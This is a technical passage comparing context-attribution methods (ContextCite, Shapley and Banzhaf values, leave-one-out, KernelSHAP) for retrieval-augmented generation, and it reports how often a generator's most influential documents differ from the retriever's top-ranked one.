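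ContextCite's regression would return Banzhaf values if it used every mask and no Lasso penalty. If the context held three copies of the only useful document, and the score were 1 with any copy present and 0 otherwise, Banzhaf values would give each copy 1/4, for a total of 3/4, while Shapley values would give each 1/3. Leave-one-out would give each copy zero, although *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as approximating leave-one-out.

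Leave-one-out is still the right method for finding the single sentence whose removal lowers the answer's probability most. *AttriBoT* reduces the computation this takes by using a smaller model in place of the original and by testing groups of sentences before individual ones. The attributions were less faithful when the substitute model was smaller.

Randl and colleagues found that LIME and several versions of KernelSHAP were about equally faithful when explaining generated answers, and that all were far more faithful than ContextCite. They attribute the gap to ContextCite producing one set of scores for the whole answer instead of one for each token. But ContextCite can explain any chosen part of an answer, so the gap may be due to how they ran it.

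### Do the retriever and the generator rely on the same documents?

Randl and colleagues also compared the retriever's ranking with the generator's use of the documents. They gave three generators the top ten documents from DRAGON or Arctic Embed 2, for 200 questions from PopQA and 100 each from two other datasets. To attribute an answer to the documents, they kept its text fixed and measured how the probability of each token changed with different sets of documents, which took 100 runs for ten documents. They fitted KernelSHAP to 200 random selections from those runs and averaged the results. In a test with five documents, this average was closer to the exact Shapley values than ordinary KernelSHAP was.

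The table shows how often the retriever's first document was not among the generator's three most influential. Each range covers the two retrievers.

| Generator | PopQA | TREC CAsT (conversational questions) | QAMPARI (questions with several answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77–78% | 34–40% | 23–28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72–75% | 32–35% | 16–21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41–42% | 45–47% | 38–41% |

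A generator that ranked the ten documents at random would score 70%, so on PopQA the first document influenced Llama and Qwen no more than expected by chance. Randl and colleagues call these cases "wasted retrieval", but the retriever isn't necessarily at fault. If the generator can answer without any documents, all their Shapley values are close to zero and their order is mostly noise. But if the retriever ranked a poor document first, the generator should have used another.

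A document's position in the prompt does not explain the mismatch. When the prompt contained five retrieved documents and five random ones, the generators tended to rely on the retrieved ones whether these came first or last. But the documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, and position may matter more in longer prompts. On PopQA and QAMPARI, close agreement between retriever and generator was more common when the answer contained the correct label. An easy question could produce both the agreement and the correct answer, so this doesn't show that making the retriever and generator agree would improve the answers.
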